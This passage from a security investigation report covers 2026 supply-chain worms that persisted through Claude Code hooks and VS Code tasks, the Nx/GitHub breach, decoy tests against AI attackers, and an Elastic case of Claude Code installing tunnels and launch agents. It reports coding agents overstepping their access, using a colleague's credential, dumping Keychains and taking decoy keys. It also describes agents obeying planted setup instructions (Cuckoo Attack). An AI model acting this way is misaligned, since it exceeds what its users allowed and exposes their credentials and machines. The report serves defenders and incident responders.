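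Some companies don't revoke a key even after someone identifies it as stolen. Truffle Security checked 64,024 Amazon keys that had leaked publicly and found 88% still active, according to Help Net Security's *TruffleHog AWS Analyze reduces remediation time on leaked AWS credentials*. Amazon had already flagged 929 of the keys as compromised, some more than three years earlier, and all 929 still worked.

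### The cost of checking the code

Grafana Labs says the intruder downloaded its code but did not alter it. However, the company's timeline includes a malicious commit and, on May 17, the removal of changes made through the compromised application accounts, so the intruder must have changed something. The company presumably means that no malicious change remained in the software its customers use.

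Its engineers scanned 1,200 repositories for signs of tampering and audited 280 GitHub applications, removing several. They did 2,300 pull request reviews in one critical repository to look for unauthorized changes, and another 1,500 security-focused reviews elsewhere. The company stopped all non-critical code changes and deployments on May 18 and finished reviewing commits on May 26. Even then, a repository could return to normal only after a full review and a move to short-lived credentials.

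Grafana Labs has not published how many hours the work took or how much it cost. If each of the 2,300 reviews took ten minutes, that one repository would have taken 383 hours, or nearly ten working weeks for one person. Git can list every change since May 11 in seconds, but somebody has to decide which ones were legitimate, and a delivery bot probably makes many that are.

The company also hired Mandiant, which worked from June 1 to June 18 and found "no evidence of code tampering or repository poisoning" in public organizations or in production repositories that supply end users. The quoted finding is useful outside confirmation, but it doesn't cover internal repositories. Mandiant relied on Grafana Labs' own logs, so it could have missed anything they didn't record.

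The company also had to do this type of work in 2025, despite the early alert. In a second post titled *Grafana security update* (2025), it reported auditing every commit in all its repositories, then every workflow and container. It also paused deployments, which delayed its announcement because the website uses the same automation. That investigation ended 16 days after the alert. Detecting an intruder early can limit what they take, but a company still has to check everything they could have changed.

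### How often attackers take a decoy

Controlled tests have measured how often AI attackers use decoys. They don't show how often human intruders do.

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) set a small AI model against a mock records service in 60 sessions. In 20 of them, a debug page leaked a real key, and the model exported the records every time. In another 20, the page was gone, and the model never succeeded. In the last 20, the page supplied a decoy key instead. The model used the decoy in 19 of those sessions, the service blocked it each time, and it never exported the records. Removing the leak was therefore enough to prevent the theft, and the decoy added only detection.

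The result of 19 out of 20 is probably higher than a company could expect, because Ghifiardi told the model which pages to use. In an earlier trial, a somewhat larger model found a real key on the debug page and took the records in six requests. In both sessions that had decoys elsewhere, it ignored them. Two sessions are too few for a rate, but they support Ghifiardi's advice to put decoys where an attacker has to look.

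Tracebit tested stronger models in a more realistic setting, with 951 attacks by ten frontier models on an Amazon environment (Brucato, 2026, *Webinar*). The models took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator access. Of the agents that got that far, 95.9% had set off a decoy before their first critical action, according to Tracebit. The median warning was eight minutes. Tracebit sells decoys and ran the test in its own environment, so companies with fewer or poorly placed decoys should expect a lower rate. If the eight minutes count from the moment the agent touched the decoy, a 30-minute logging delay would make many of the warnings useless.

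In Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), 70 of 71 attacks reached at least one objective when the environment contained only standard decoys. Tracebit then added nine techniques for misleading agents or wasting their time, such as a fake security report that labeled real targets as decoys. With all nine in place, only 13 of 70 attacks succeeded. But OpenAI's Astra succeeded in eight of its ten attempts, and Tracebit says it has found more capable models harder to deceive.

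### Staff, scanners and agents that set off decoys

Before Grafana Labs announced its decoys internally, several employees set them off while looking around, so a decoy alert does not always mean a break-in. Telling employees about the decoys reduces these alarms, but it may also warn a dishonest employee.

Security teams also set off decoys, because they search for leaked secrets with the same tools as attackers. Thinkst's *Why am I seeing this note?* explains that Thinkst marks alerts that look like TruffleHog scans and lets customers ignore similar ones. A customer who ignored them could miss an attack like the one in April 2025, when the alert also came from TruffleHog. Grafana Labs has since made TruffleHog a required step in its builds, so it has to distinguish its own scans from an intruder's. It would be safer to ignore only alerts that match the address and schedule of a known scan.

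Coding agents are a newer source of false alarms because they may look for another credential when their own doesn't work. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested three models on simulated continuations of real coding sessions. The agent's GitHub credential stopped working, and a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions.

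If that credential had been a decoy, each of those sessions would have raised a false alarm. The rate among agents that saw the credential must be higher, since some never came across it. In everyday work, the rate is probably lower because most tasks don't involve a rejected login. But an agent can take a decoy even when its own key works. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent with the correct key in its instructions chose the decoy from the debug page instead and lost access.

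Tracebit expects a company's approved coding agents to set off a decoy eventually. It says its product labels each alert to show whether an approved agent caused it. The label identifies the program but not whose instructions it was following. In Mitiga's interview case, the developer's own copy of Cursor carried out the attacker's instructions. If Cursor had been on the approved list and the stolen key had been a decoy, a team that ignored alerts caused by approved agents would have missed the theft.

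Some decoys are made for agents' settings. Thinkst (2026) offers a fake server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. The server can raise an alarm when a program connects, or only when the program tries to use one of the server's tools. An alarm on connection could go off every time a developer's agent starts, if the agent connects to all its servers automatically. An alarm on tool use avoids this but misses an intruder who connects and looks around without using a tool.

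Zeltser suggests listing the decoy server in Claude Code's settings but disabling it there, so that the developer's agent doesn't use it. An intruder who copies the settings and tries the server from another machine would still trigger it. A hijacked agent on the developer's machine probably wouldn't, because the server would be disabled in its settings too.

Since an alert may come from a legitimate agent, Ghifiardi recommends a response that is narrow and easy to reverse. In the trials, the decoy key triggered a 15-minute block on only the client that used it.

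## Persistence in agent and editor settings (Mini Shai-Hulud, 2026)

Mini Shai-Hulud, the worm behind the theft at Grafana Labs in May 2026, stayed on infected machines by changing settings that Claude Code and the editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) act on automatically. Opening the project could restart the malware even after a developer had deleted the infected package.

*Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026), an analysis by the code-scanning company Semgrep, dates the start of this series of attacks to April 29, when attackers compromised four packages for SAP developers. On May 11, they published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes. By the next day, Semgrep had counted 172 infected packages on npm and PyPI, the main Python registry.

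The malware searched for the usual cloud keys, SSH keys and tokens, but also for Claude Code's settings and the configuration of the tool servers that agents connect to. It sent what it found to the attackers' server. Like the Nx malware, it could also put the data in a public GitHub repository, but it did so only if that server and a backup channel both failed, and it encrypted the contents. Searching for these repositories, of which Semgrep counted 359, would therefore miss most victims, and the victims it did find could not read the files to learn what had been stolen.

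### Two settings files that restarted the malware

Claude Code's SessionStart hook can run a command whenever a session starts, and VS Code can run a task whenever someone opens a folder. Teams use these features to start a test server or print a project's status. The worm added a SessionStart hook to `.claude/settings.json` and a task marked `folderOpen` to `.vscode/tasks.json`. Either one ran the malware again from a copy in the project, `.claude/router_runtime.js`. Claude Code runs the hook itself, so a cautious model does not prevent this. VS Code runs the task only if the user has allowed automatic tasks for that folder.

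npm keeps installed packages in a folder called node_modules and deletes them from there when a developer uninstalls them. The two settings files are elsewhere in the project, so uninstalling the package leaves them in place, as VentureBeat points out.

Claude Code reads settings from both the user's home directory and the repository. `~/.claude/settings.json` applies to every project the user opens on that machine, while `.claude/settings.json` in a repository applies to everyone who opens the repository. Mini Shai-Hulud used both locations. Borecraft (2026), relaying Wiz's analysis, reports that the malware copied its scripts into the home directory's Claude Code and VS Code folders. If it had a valid GitHub token, it also committed its files to every repository the victim could change.

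Wiping the laptop removes anything in the home directory, but the code host still has the malicious commit, and the developer downloads it again with the next clone. Any colleague who downloads the commit and opens the project in Claude Code can also be compromised, without installing a package. The commit at least leaves a record of what changed, while a home directory normally has no change history and colleagues never review it.

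*Mini Shai-Hulud Claude Code or VS Code Persistence Hook Injection Analytic* (Beardslee, 2026) describes a test version of a rule that raises an alarm when a suspicious process edits either settings file. The rule should work on the first infected machine, but it would probably miss the files on a colleague's machine, where Git writes them as part of an ordinary download. Detecting those cases requires an alarm from the code host when one account adds the same files to many repositories.

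### Where to look and what to compare

An investigator should read the files in a plain text viewer or on the code host's website, because opening the project in an editor or agent could run them. These are the main places to check:

| Where to look | A legitimate entry | Trusted earlier state |
|---|---|---|
| Agent settings and hooks, such as `.claude/settings.json` | A hook that runs the project's formatter after an edit | The last reviewed commit; for the home directory, a backup or the company's template |
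| Instruction and memory files, such as `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` and Cursor's rules | Build commands and coding conventions | The last reviewed commit; for memories, a backup and the session in which the agent saved them |
| Tool-server configuration, such as `.mcp.json` and `.codex/config.toml` | A server the team uses, from a known package at a fixed version | The last reviewed commit and the team's list of approved servers |
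| Editor tasks in `.vscode/tasks.json` | A build or test that a developer starts by hand | The last reviewed commit |
| Shell startup files, such as `.zshrc` and `.bashrc` | Shortcuts, and lines that tell the shell where to find installed tools | A backup, or the developer's own repository of settings |
| Launch services: LaunchAgents on macOS, systemd on Linux, scheduled tasks and Run keys on Windows | A signed updater for a program that is installed | An earlier inventory from the endpoint software, or a similar machine that was never exposed |

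The earlier state must be from before the first possible infection. For this worm, a backup from May 10 is too late if the developer installed one of the SAP packages on April 30. In *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, Infinum, a software company that checked its own staff's machines, describes reviewing its cloud logs from April 29 onward.

It is better to list every settings entry that can run something, along with the event that triggers it, than to compare hashes of the whole file. Agents change their own settings in normal use, for example when a developer permanently approves a command, and any such change alters the hash. In an invented example, a project's settings from April 20 contain one hook, which formats files after an edit. By May 13, the agent has permission to run tests, the formatter has a new option, and a SessionStart hook runs `.vscode/setup.mjs`. The first two changes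 would have altered the hash on their own, but the list shows one new command that runs automatically, which somebody on the team should be able to explain.

That new hook matches the one in Beardslee's rule. The worm's Claude Code hook ran a script from VS Code's folder, and its VS Code task ran one from Claude Code's folder. Developers have little reason to write a hook that runs a script from another tool's folder.

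The malware's filename changed from `execution.js` in the April attacks to `router_runtime.js` two weeks later, so a search for known filenames can miss newer versions. OpenSourceMalware recommends searching every repository for `folderOpen` tasks that nobody on the team wrote, because several unrelated groups use the same trick. Its list of warning signs for the April attacks also includes an unfamiliar workflow called `format-check.yml` and a branch whose name begins with "dependabout", a near copy of the name of GitHub's update tool, Dependabot.

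Instruction files need to be read differently because a plain sentence can redirect the agent, as in Mitiga's interview case. If the file is in a repository, the reviewer can see who added the sentence and when. Memory files are harder to check because the agent writes them itself and nobody approves each change. If a memory contains a web address or mentions credentials, the investigator should find the session where the agent saved it and check whether the user asked for it or the agent picked it up from a web page.

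For shell startup files and launch services, the program an entry starts is more informative than the entry's name. The malicious Nx Console extension that resulted from this attack installed a LaunchAgent called `com.user.kitty-monitor.plist` and a Python backdoor in a folder called kitty. Kitty is also a legitimate terminal program, so a developer who uses it might overlook both, but a terminal doesn't need a background service that runs `cat.py`. An unfamiliar launch agent doesn't prove an intrusion, since coding agents sometimes create them during ordinary work.

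### Code that runs before the first prompt

A project can run code without using hooks or tasks, so checking only those is not enough. In August 2026, Datadog Security Labs tested Codex and Claude Code with projects that the developer had marked as trusted. Codex makes developers review each project hook separately, but it started a local tool server defined in the project's `.codex/config.toml` without that review. In Claude Code, the project's settings changed the list of folders where the system looks for programs, so when Claude Code ran Git at startup to learn about the repository, it ran a program named `git` from inside the project. Neither case required a response from the model or approval of a command. The fake Git could also call the real one, so the session would continue normally.

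The comparison with an earlier state therefore has to include environment settings, especially `PATH`, and any scripts the settings refer to. Codex's review covers a hook's definition but not the script it starts, so an attacker could change the script without changing the approved hook.

Datadog Security Labs recommends searching the agent, editor and development-container folders for words such as `command`, `PATH`, `NODE_OPTIONS` and `runOn`. Matches show where to start reading, but a lack of matches does not show that a project is safe. On the endpoint, it recommends watching for agents that run a copy of Git, Python, Node or a shell located inside the project folder, particularly before the first prompt. Ordinary tool servers will cause false alarms for Python and Node. Git should cause far fewer, because the real program is normally in a system folder and a project rarely has a reason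 to supply its own.

An agent can also write the malicious setting itself while carrying out a developer's request. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Attack*, tested this with nine combinations of agent and editor. They asked each agent to install a tool server by following a repository's instructions, which they had altered to include an extra command. In eight combinations, the agent added the command to the server's configuration, and the command ran when the server started. The paper's abstract reports success in all nine, but its results show that Cursor did not run the command. The researchers think Cursor was filtering one kind of combined command and expect that the attack would still have worked through other configuration files.

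With automatic approval on, six of the eight successful attacks needed no approval from the user. With it off, users had to approve between one and five steps, most of them ordinary parts of the installation. Most of the editors did not show the command that started the server. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, are now old, and a current one might detect the altered instructions. That would not help with a setting already in place, because the editor runs it without involving the model.

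In a survey of 124 users for the same paper, 80% had let an agent set up a development environment from a README file or were very willing to. An investigator may therefore find that a legitimate agent edited a settings file while doing what the developer asked. The record of who changed the file would look normal, and only the added command would be suspicious. If that command downloads the malware each time it runs, antivirus software can delete the downloaded file but leave the command in place to download it again.

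### Why revoking the token first could destroy the evidence

Faster revocation would have limited the damage in the earlier cases, but with Mini Shai-Hulud, revoking a stolen GitHub token before isolating the machine could cause the malware to delete the victim's files. Semgrep found that the malware installs a script called `gh-token-monitor.sh` as a background service on Linux and macOS. Every 60 seconds, the script uses the stolen token to request the user's profile from GitHub. If GitHub returns a 40x error, as it does for a revoked token, the script deletes the contents of the home directory.

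Other companies have reported the same behavior. Penligent cites the security company Snyk for the same 60-second check and destructive response, and says Mend, another security company, described the same broad pattern. VentureBeat and Borecraft both credit Wiz with the finding. The mechanism is well documented, though Semgrep does not name any victim who lost files to it.

When the malware stored stolen data on GitHub and the victim belonged to no organization, its commit message began with the threat `IfYouRevokeThisTokenItWillWipeTheComputerOfTheOwner`. Semgrep showed two such commits and thought both were probably the attackers' own tests.

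The home directory is also where an investigator would find the agent's session records, its settings and the shell startup files. A safe order has to protect these without leaving the thief with a working token for longer than necessary:

1. Cut the machine off from the network but leave it running, so that the contents of its memory survive.
2. At the same time, remove the employee from the company's GitHub organization. This should not set off the script, because the token can still fetch the user's profile.
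3. Once the machine is definitely offline, revoke the token and rotate the other credentials from a clean computer.
4. Copy the memory and disk, including the script and the entry that launches it.
5. Rebuild the machine, or at least remove the script, before reconnecting it.

Disconnecting the machine by blocking its traffic at a company proxy could be risky, because some proxies answer blocked requests with their own 403 page, which the script might interpret as a revoked token. Dropping the traffic altogether avoids this, because the script then receives no answer. Suspending an employer-managed account is also riskier than removing a personal account from the organization, because suspension might make the profile request fail.

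Infinum's more cautious plan was to isolate the machine, copy the disk, confirm that the script could no longer be triggered, and only then rotate credentials. This order protects the machine best, but copying a disk can take hours, and in the Nx case below, the intruder used a stolen token within a minute. If the isolation is reliable, steps 3 and 4 can run in parallel. If it isn't, Infinum's order is better when the machine's files matter more than what the token can access.

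A company also needs to know which machines are infected before it revokes tokens in bulk, because revoking them could wipe a laptop that nobody has isolated. Infinum used its device-management software to search every machine for a lock file that the malware leaves in the temporary folder. The search didn't disturb any running process and found no infected machines. Tokens stolen from a temporary build machine that no longer exists can be revoked immediately.

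Borecraft reports that the script stops by itself after 24 hours. This reduces the danger when a company discovers an infection late, but isolation is still needed because the malware may have run again since the first infection, as it did on the Nx contributor's machine.

### Valid provenance from a hijacked build

Unlike the malicious Nx releases of 2025, the TanStack ones had valid provenance, because they did come from the project's own build system.

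TanStack had a workflow that ran code from outsiders' pull requests with the main repository's permissions. The attacker used it to place altered files in a cache where build jobs keep downloaded packages for reuse. Later that day, a maintainer merged an unrelated change, and the release job loaded the cache and ran the attacker's code. The code took the job's short-lived identity token from memory and used it to publish the packages. According to Penligent's summary of TanStack's postmortem, nobody stole an npm token. Trusted publishing, npm's system for replacing permanent tokens with short-lived ones, accepted the request because it came from the approved workflow.

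The provenance correctly identified the repository and the workflow, but it could not show that the job had also run code from a poisoned cache. Semgrep calls this the first documented case of malicious packages with valid provenance at Build Level 3 of SLSA, a framework that grades protection against tampering with builds.

Provenance still helped investigators find the build that had produced the packages. To stop the release, TanStack would have needed to check whether anyone had decided to publish. Requiring a second person to approve each release would do that, provided the attacker's code could not bypass the approval. The sudden appearance of 84 versions, an average of two per package, would also have been a reason to hold them for review.

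People who installed the packages had fewer options, but a minimum age for new packages, which Trigger.dev adopted after its own break-in, would have helped. Security companies identified the malware about six minutes after the first release, but people could still install affected versions until npm finished removing them late that evening.

### From TanStack to GitHub's own repositories

One of those people was a contributor to Nx, who installed packages for a project outside the Nx organization at 20:43:01 UTC on May 11. The packages included a TanStack version that was 77 minutes old. Hsu explains in *Postmortem*, an account for the Nx team, that the project had set a minimum package age of seven days, which should have blocked this version. But the project also specified a version of its package manager, pnpm, that was too old to support the setting, so pnpm ignored it without a warning.

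The malware found the contributor's GitHub token, and the intruder pushed a malicious commit 50 seconds after the installation began. The commit added a workflow to steal the organization's secrets and used a forged author name imitating a trusted bot. At 20:44:15, the intruder began deleting runs of a workflow named "CodeQL Analysis", a name probably chosen to make the stolen access look like GitHub's code scanner of the same name. More deletions followed less than an hour later.

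These deletions were in GitHub's audit log more than six days before anyone at Nx noticed the intrusion. Nx did not monitor the log for them or stream it to a security system. When the TanStack attack became public early on May 12, the team checked its internal repositories and found nothing, because the infected package was in someone else's project. A search of contributors' machines would have been more likely to find it.

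The intruder returned on the night of May 15 with a different client program, which could mean a second person or a buyer. Nx's log shows the last use of the token at 00:04:07 on May 16. The postmortem says the token was in use for about five days and four hours, but its timestamps give four days and three hours.

On May 18 at 12:30, the attacker published version 18.95.0 of Nx Console as the compromised contributor. Nx required a second person's approval for some releases, but not for this extension. The upload also passed Microsoft's automated checks. Six minutes later, a maintainer received the email that Microsoft's marketplace sends after every upload and realized that nobody had planned a release. The maintainer had withdrawn the extension from Microsoft's marketplace by 12:48. Open VSX, a separate marketplace used by editors such as Cursor, sends no such email, and the malicious version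 stayed there until 13:09.

Microsoft counted 28 installations of the malicious version, while Nx's software recorded about 6,000 activations. The figures measure different things, and Nx had not reconciled them when it published its postmortem. One of the infected machines belonged to a GitHub employee.

GitHub detected the compromise on May 18, the day the extension appeared. According to its *Investigation update* (2026), GitHub removed the extension, isolated the device and began rotating critical secrets that day, starting with the most powerful. The attacker claimed to have taken about 3,800 internal repositories, which GitHub called consistent with its findings so far. GitHub does not name the extension, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) identifies it as Nx Console 18.95.0.

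GitHub detected the compromise quickly and limited the intruder's access to less than a day, but the intruder still copied the repositories. GitHub found no evidence that the attack had affected customers' own repositories, although some of the internal repositories contained excerpts from support conversations. GitHub did not identify in its statement the signal that revealed the compromise.

On May 26, GitHub announced that it was also replacing the key that signs updates for GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of its software that customers run themselves. It called this a precaution and said that all the program files it hosted were valid. Administrators had to install the new public key, or their servers would reject future updates. The investigation was ongoing, and GitHub promised a fuller report when it ended.

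The Canadian alert recommends checking build logs for unexpected cloning, unauthorized pushes and suspicious commits after May 18, especially from bot accounts. For companies that had the extension, it recommends rotating all credentials exposed on developers' machines between May 11 and May 20. Other victims of the TanStack attack included OpenAI and Mistral AI, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026).

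### Attacks since the summer

The worm kept returning in new forms. On May 19, a wave hit 317 packages in the @antv family in 22 minutes, according to the security company Armor. In June, the Miasma campaign committed similar startup files for several coding agents to public repositories. On August 5, Muncaster (2026) reported in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that a new worm, ChainDrop, had infected more than 400 packages.

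Later that month, attackers published ten malicious versions of a code-generation tool, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). A company that treated valid provenance as proof of safety would have accepted malicious packages in both May and August.

In September, the security company Aikido found an already documented version of the malware in four new npm releases. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that it had last appeared 111 days earlier, which would be about May 19. This is a good reason to keep old file hashes and names in detection rules after an attack seems to be over.

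Some victims also reinfected themselves. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes cases handled by the incident response company Sygnia, in which companies had published infected packages and also used them internally. Restoring a clean machine with the company's own software could start the infection again. Sygnia recommends rebuilding the release system from trusted sources instead of only deleting the bad package. A repository with a malicious SessionStart hook can also reinfect a rebuilt machine, so it has to be clean before anyone opens it there.

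On October 8, Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) reported that version 0.5.144 of Tensorlake's official npm package contained credential-stealing malware. Antipov's *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём* (2026) reported that revoking the stolen key could again trigger file destruction. As in the TanStack attack five months earlier, responders had to isolate an infected machine before revoking its tokens.

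## Persistence that might be legitimate (an Elastic investigation, July 2026)

A launch agent is a settings file that makes macOS start a program at login and can also make macOS restart it whenever it stops. The malicious Nx Console extension installed one, but coding agents also install them for developers who want a program to stay running. In July 2026, Elastic investigated a Mac on which shells started by Claude Code had sent a username and password to a temporary public address, opened tunnels to a local service and installed launch agents to keep those tunnels open. Elastic could not tell whether this was an intrusion or a developer making a private dashboard reachable from outside.

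### Four days on one Mac

Elastic found the Mac on July 23 through two separate searches. One started from a domain that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning site, had flagged, and the other from a group of endpoint alerts that included one for persistence. Elastic then found that the Mac had been producing alerts since July 20.

| Date | Activity | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| July 20 | VPN programs appear on the Mac | Malicious file |
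| July 21 | A Python script in the temporary folder contacts an analytics service | Suspicious Python Script Execution and Network Connection |
| July 22 | Coding agents start far more programs than before | GenAI or MCP Server Child Process Execution |
| July 23 | A shell under Claude Code logs in to a web application at a temporary address | Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain |
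| July 23 | Cloudflare's tunnel program publishes a local service | Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Web Service |
| July 23 | A second tunnel program, ngrok, appears in the project folder | Malicious file |
| July 23 | The session installs launch agents for the tunnels | Persistence via GenAI Tool |
| July 23 | The session searches for related running programs | Process Discovery via Built-In Applications |

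A tunnel program connects from the laptop to a provider, which publishes a web address and forwards visitors' requests through that connection. Anyone with the address can then reach the service on the laptop, and nobody has to open a port in the firewall. Intruders use free tunnels to get back into a machine, but developers also use them to show others unfinished work.

The login command retried the page until it responded normally, then sent the username and password, requested a summary and extracted the amount spent. The page's address came from localhost.run, a free tunnel service. Later commands did much the same at a Cloudflare address and also requested advertising figures. Claude Code had been running with an option that reduces the number of approval prompts.

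The launch agents had names ending in words such as "server", "ngrok", "tunnel" and "watchdog". The session set the watchdog to run every 60 seconds, loaded it and checked that the login page still responded at the public address.

Each alert covered one kind of event. The two network rules checked destinations, and the persistence rule checked startup items. The child-process rule, which Elastic calls a building block, records the programs an agent started, including harmless ones such as `git status`, as context for other alerts. None of these rules linked the login to the tunnel or the tunnel to the launch agents, so the analysts had to work out the sequence themselves.

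### A dashboard or an intruder

Several details suggest an intrusion. Somebody sent a password to an anonymous address on a free service. The repeated requests resembled malware checking in with its server, and one status message was in Russian. There was more than one tunnel, with a watchdog to maintain access, and scanners had labeled some of the programs malicious. On July 21, the ordinary `cat` utility had written to the file where Claude Code keeps its memory of a project. An intruder could use that file to influence later sessions.

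Most of these details also have ordinary explanations. Waiting for a page to respond is a normal way to test a web application that has just started. The Russian word means "check", and a Russian-speaking developer or an agent working for one might well write it. ngrok is a common developer tool, although VirusTotal labels it a hacking tool or adware. Claude Code can update its memory through a shell command, which would appear in the telemetry as `cat`. The Python script seems to have requested data from the analytics service rather than sent any out. The search for running programs looked for parts of the same project, not for security software.

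The dashboard explanation seems more likely because it accounts for nearly everything with one purpose. In that account, a developer wanted to see advertising costs away from the laptop, and the agent kept adding pieces until the link stayed up. But an intruder who had found such a dashboard could have used the agent to publish it, and the telemetry would look almost the same. Elastic also leaves open whether the first login was a test of the developer's own application or access to somebody else's exposed service. One launch agent had "lhr" in its name, as localhost.run's addresses do, which suggests that the Mac itself was running the localhost.run tunnel.

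The company can act before it settles the question. Even if the explanation is harmless, the login page of a private application was open to the internet, and endpoint software had recorded its password in a command line. Elastic recommends treating such a case as high severity either way. Responders could copy the launch agents and session files, close the tunnels and change the password, then take more time to find out who asked for the setup.

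### Evidence that could decide

The session transcript would be the most useful evidence. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves transcripts in plain text, including command output and the contents of files it reads. If the developer typed a request to put the dashboard online, an intrusion would be much less likely. If the instruction first appeared in a web page or a file, that would suggest prompt injection. If there was no instruction at all, that would suggest a malicious hook or malware that started the agent.

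Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, so the transcript of the July 23 session might have been gone by late August. This cleanup doesn't delete memory files, so the text written on July 21 could survive longer. A missing transcript proves little, because users can also turn transcripts off or delete a project's records with one command.

A central copy, like the one Elastic makes with Cursor's hooks, would be safer. In *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*, Niemi describes how Elastic's security team collects events directly from Claude Code. The events include the user's prompts, the agent's tool calls and what approved each call (the user, a hook or a setting). Each event has a session identifier and a sequence number, so an analyst can rebuild the session in order and match it by time with the endpoint's record of what the commands did.

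On the July Mac, the approval entries might have shown only that a setting had allowed the commands. The prompts would have been more informative, but this telemetry is off by default. Even when a company turns it on, the text of prompts and the details of tool calls are left out unless the company enables them separately. According to Anthropic, a repository's settings can also switch off parts of the telemetry unless the company has fixed those settings centrally. Missing events could therefore result from the defaults, a developer's choice or an attacker's changes.

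An interview with the developer would be quicker. Before showing the developer any alerts, the investigator should ask what was running on the laptop and who needed to reach it. The investigator can then check the answers against the project's Git history, the advertising account and the owner of the ngrok account. If the application kept a log, the investigator could also look for visits to the dashboard from unfamiliar addresses to see whether anyone else had been using it.

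However, a developer's denial would not prove an intrusion. Fishbein (2026) points out in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* that people are often unaware of what their agents have done under their accounts. A developer who asked for a link that keeps working may never have heard of a launch agent. Elastic doesn't report an interview or a session transcript, which is probably why the case stayed open.

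### What a trusted parent can tell an analyst

On this Mac, Claude Code mostly started shells, which then started the other programs. As in the Nx attack, a rule therefore has to check more than a program's immediate parent, which here was usually `zsh`. Process-ancestry rules compare the whole chain of parent processes with a list of known agents.

A match shows that the agent's process was involved, but not who gave the instruction. A developer's request, text planted in a web page and a malicious hook can all lead to a command that descends from Claude Code. The parent program's signature is valid in all three cases, so it doesn't show whether the command is malicious.

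Launch agents also break the chain of parent processes. macOS starts them through its service manager, launchd, so a tunnel that restarts after login no longer has Claude Code among its ancestors. Elastic first saw ngrok under a shell and later under launchd. A rule based on process ancestry can catch the installation of a launch agent but would miss everything the launch agent starts afterward.

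Huntress' *AI Agent Security Risks* describes a user who used Codex to troubleshoot a computer without knowing that cryptocurrency miners and credential thieves had already infected it. Codex's commands resembled an attacker's, so an analyst who traced them to Codex and assumed there was only one culprit might have dismissed the real infection or blamed Codex for it.

One command that Elastic's child-process rule records looks especially like theft. It reads the "Claude Code-credentials" entry from the macOS Keychain, the system's password store, and prints the login token. This is normal behavior, because Claude Code stores its credentials in the Keychain, as Anthropic documents, and has to read them back.

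But Silverfort's *Skipping the lock* (July 2026) found that any program running as the same user could make the same request without a password prompt. The item grants access to Apple's general-purpose `security` tool, which any program can run, instead of only to Claude Code. Ancestry does help here, because a read that descends from Claude Code is probably routine, while one from a package installer or an editor extension deserves an alert. It would not expose a hijacked agent, whose reads also descend from Claude Code, so Silverfort recommends a second alert for when the same token appears on two machines.

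Silverfort tested version 2.1.185. Anthropic first ruled the report out of scope because Anthropic treats all of a user's own programs as trusted. It later said it was considering tightening access to the Keychain item as an extra safeguard.

Elastic also describes three shorter cases from other machines:

- Under Claude Code, Apple-signed Python and scripting tools wrote JavaScript to the temporary folder and ran it repeatedly.
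- A Cursor session tried to dump the decrypted Keychain and filter the output for tokens belonging to Linear, a project-management service, and to the agent's tool servers. Endpoint software blocked it.
- Claude Code, running without permission prompts, downloaded an unsigned program over an unencrypted connection. It tried to remove the mark that macOS puts on downloaded files and to re-sign the program, then tested a shell startup file as a possible place for persistence.

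The narrow filter in the Cursor case is consistent with an agent looking for a token it needed. Fishbein describes an agent that wrote an entire Keychain to a temporary file to retrieve its own credentials and those for cloud services, with no attacker involved. The third case is harder to explain innocently. A developer might re-sign a homemade program to make it run, but that doesn't require testing a startup file. Elastic doesn't say whether any of the three cases was malicious.

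### One intrusion among 25,000 false alarms

Agents run so many commands that even a small error rate produces too many alerts for analysts to investigate each one this thoroughly. The 13 million tool calls in Elastic's Cursor records work out to roughly 160 to 220 per machine per working day, if every machine took part from the start. Some of those calls only read or edited files, so 100 commands per machine per day is a reasonable figure to start with in an example.

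The other numbers in the example are assumptions. A company has 1,000 developers, so their agents start 100,000 commands a day. One command in 1,000 sets off a false alarm. There is one real intrusion in a year of 250 working days, and it sets off three alarms, one each for credentials, a tunnel and persistence.

The company gets 100 false alarms a day, or 25,000 a year. Any particular alarm has a 3 in 25,003 chance, or about 1 in 8,300, of belonging to the intrusion. If an analyst needs 20 minutes per alarm, checking them all takes 33 hours a day, more than four full-time jobs. Rules that produced a tenth as many false alarms would still produce 2,500 a year.

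Requiring different outcomes in the same agent session sharply reduces the number. Suppose four harmless sessions a day produce at least two of the three outcomes, and one a week produces all three.

| What raises an alarm | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one outcome | 25,000 | 1 in 8,300 | 33 hours a day |
| Two different outcomes in a session | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 80 minutes a day |
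| All three outcomes in a session | 50 | 1 in 51 | 20 minutes a week |

Even the strictest rule is wrong 98% of the time. Like the three cloud-key signals, the outcomes are not independent, because a private dashboard needs a login, a tunnel and something to keep the tunnel open. The July Mac would have set off the alarm for all three, and somebody would still have had to read the transcript or talk to the developer, which is feasible with one such case a week.

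Real data suggest that the assumed odds are not overly pessimistic. Fishbein examined about 73,000 AI-related alerts from many companies and classed 94.1% as noise, 5.8% as genuine security risks without an attack, and 0.02% as real attacks. The attacks, about 15 alerts, were phishing messages that used AI companies' names as bait, and none involved a compromise caused by a company's own agent. These figures depend on correct classification, though, because a hijacked agent whose activity looked like a busy developer's would have been counted as noise.

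One of the risks in that data closely resembled Elastic's case. An AI code editor started ngrok and opened a public tunnel to a user's machine with the user's own account. Fishbein judged that the intent was harmless but that the tunnel still exposed the machine.

### What correlation misses

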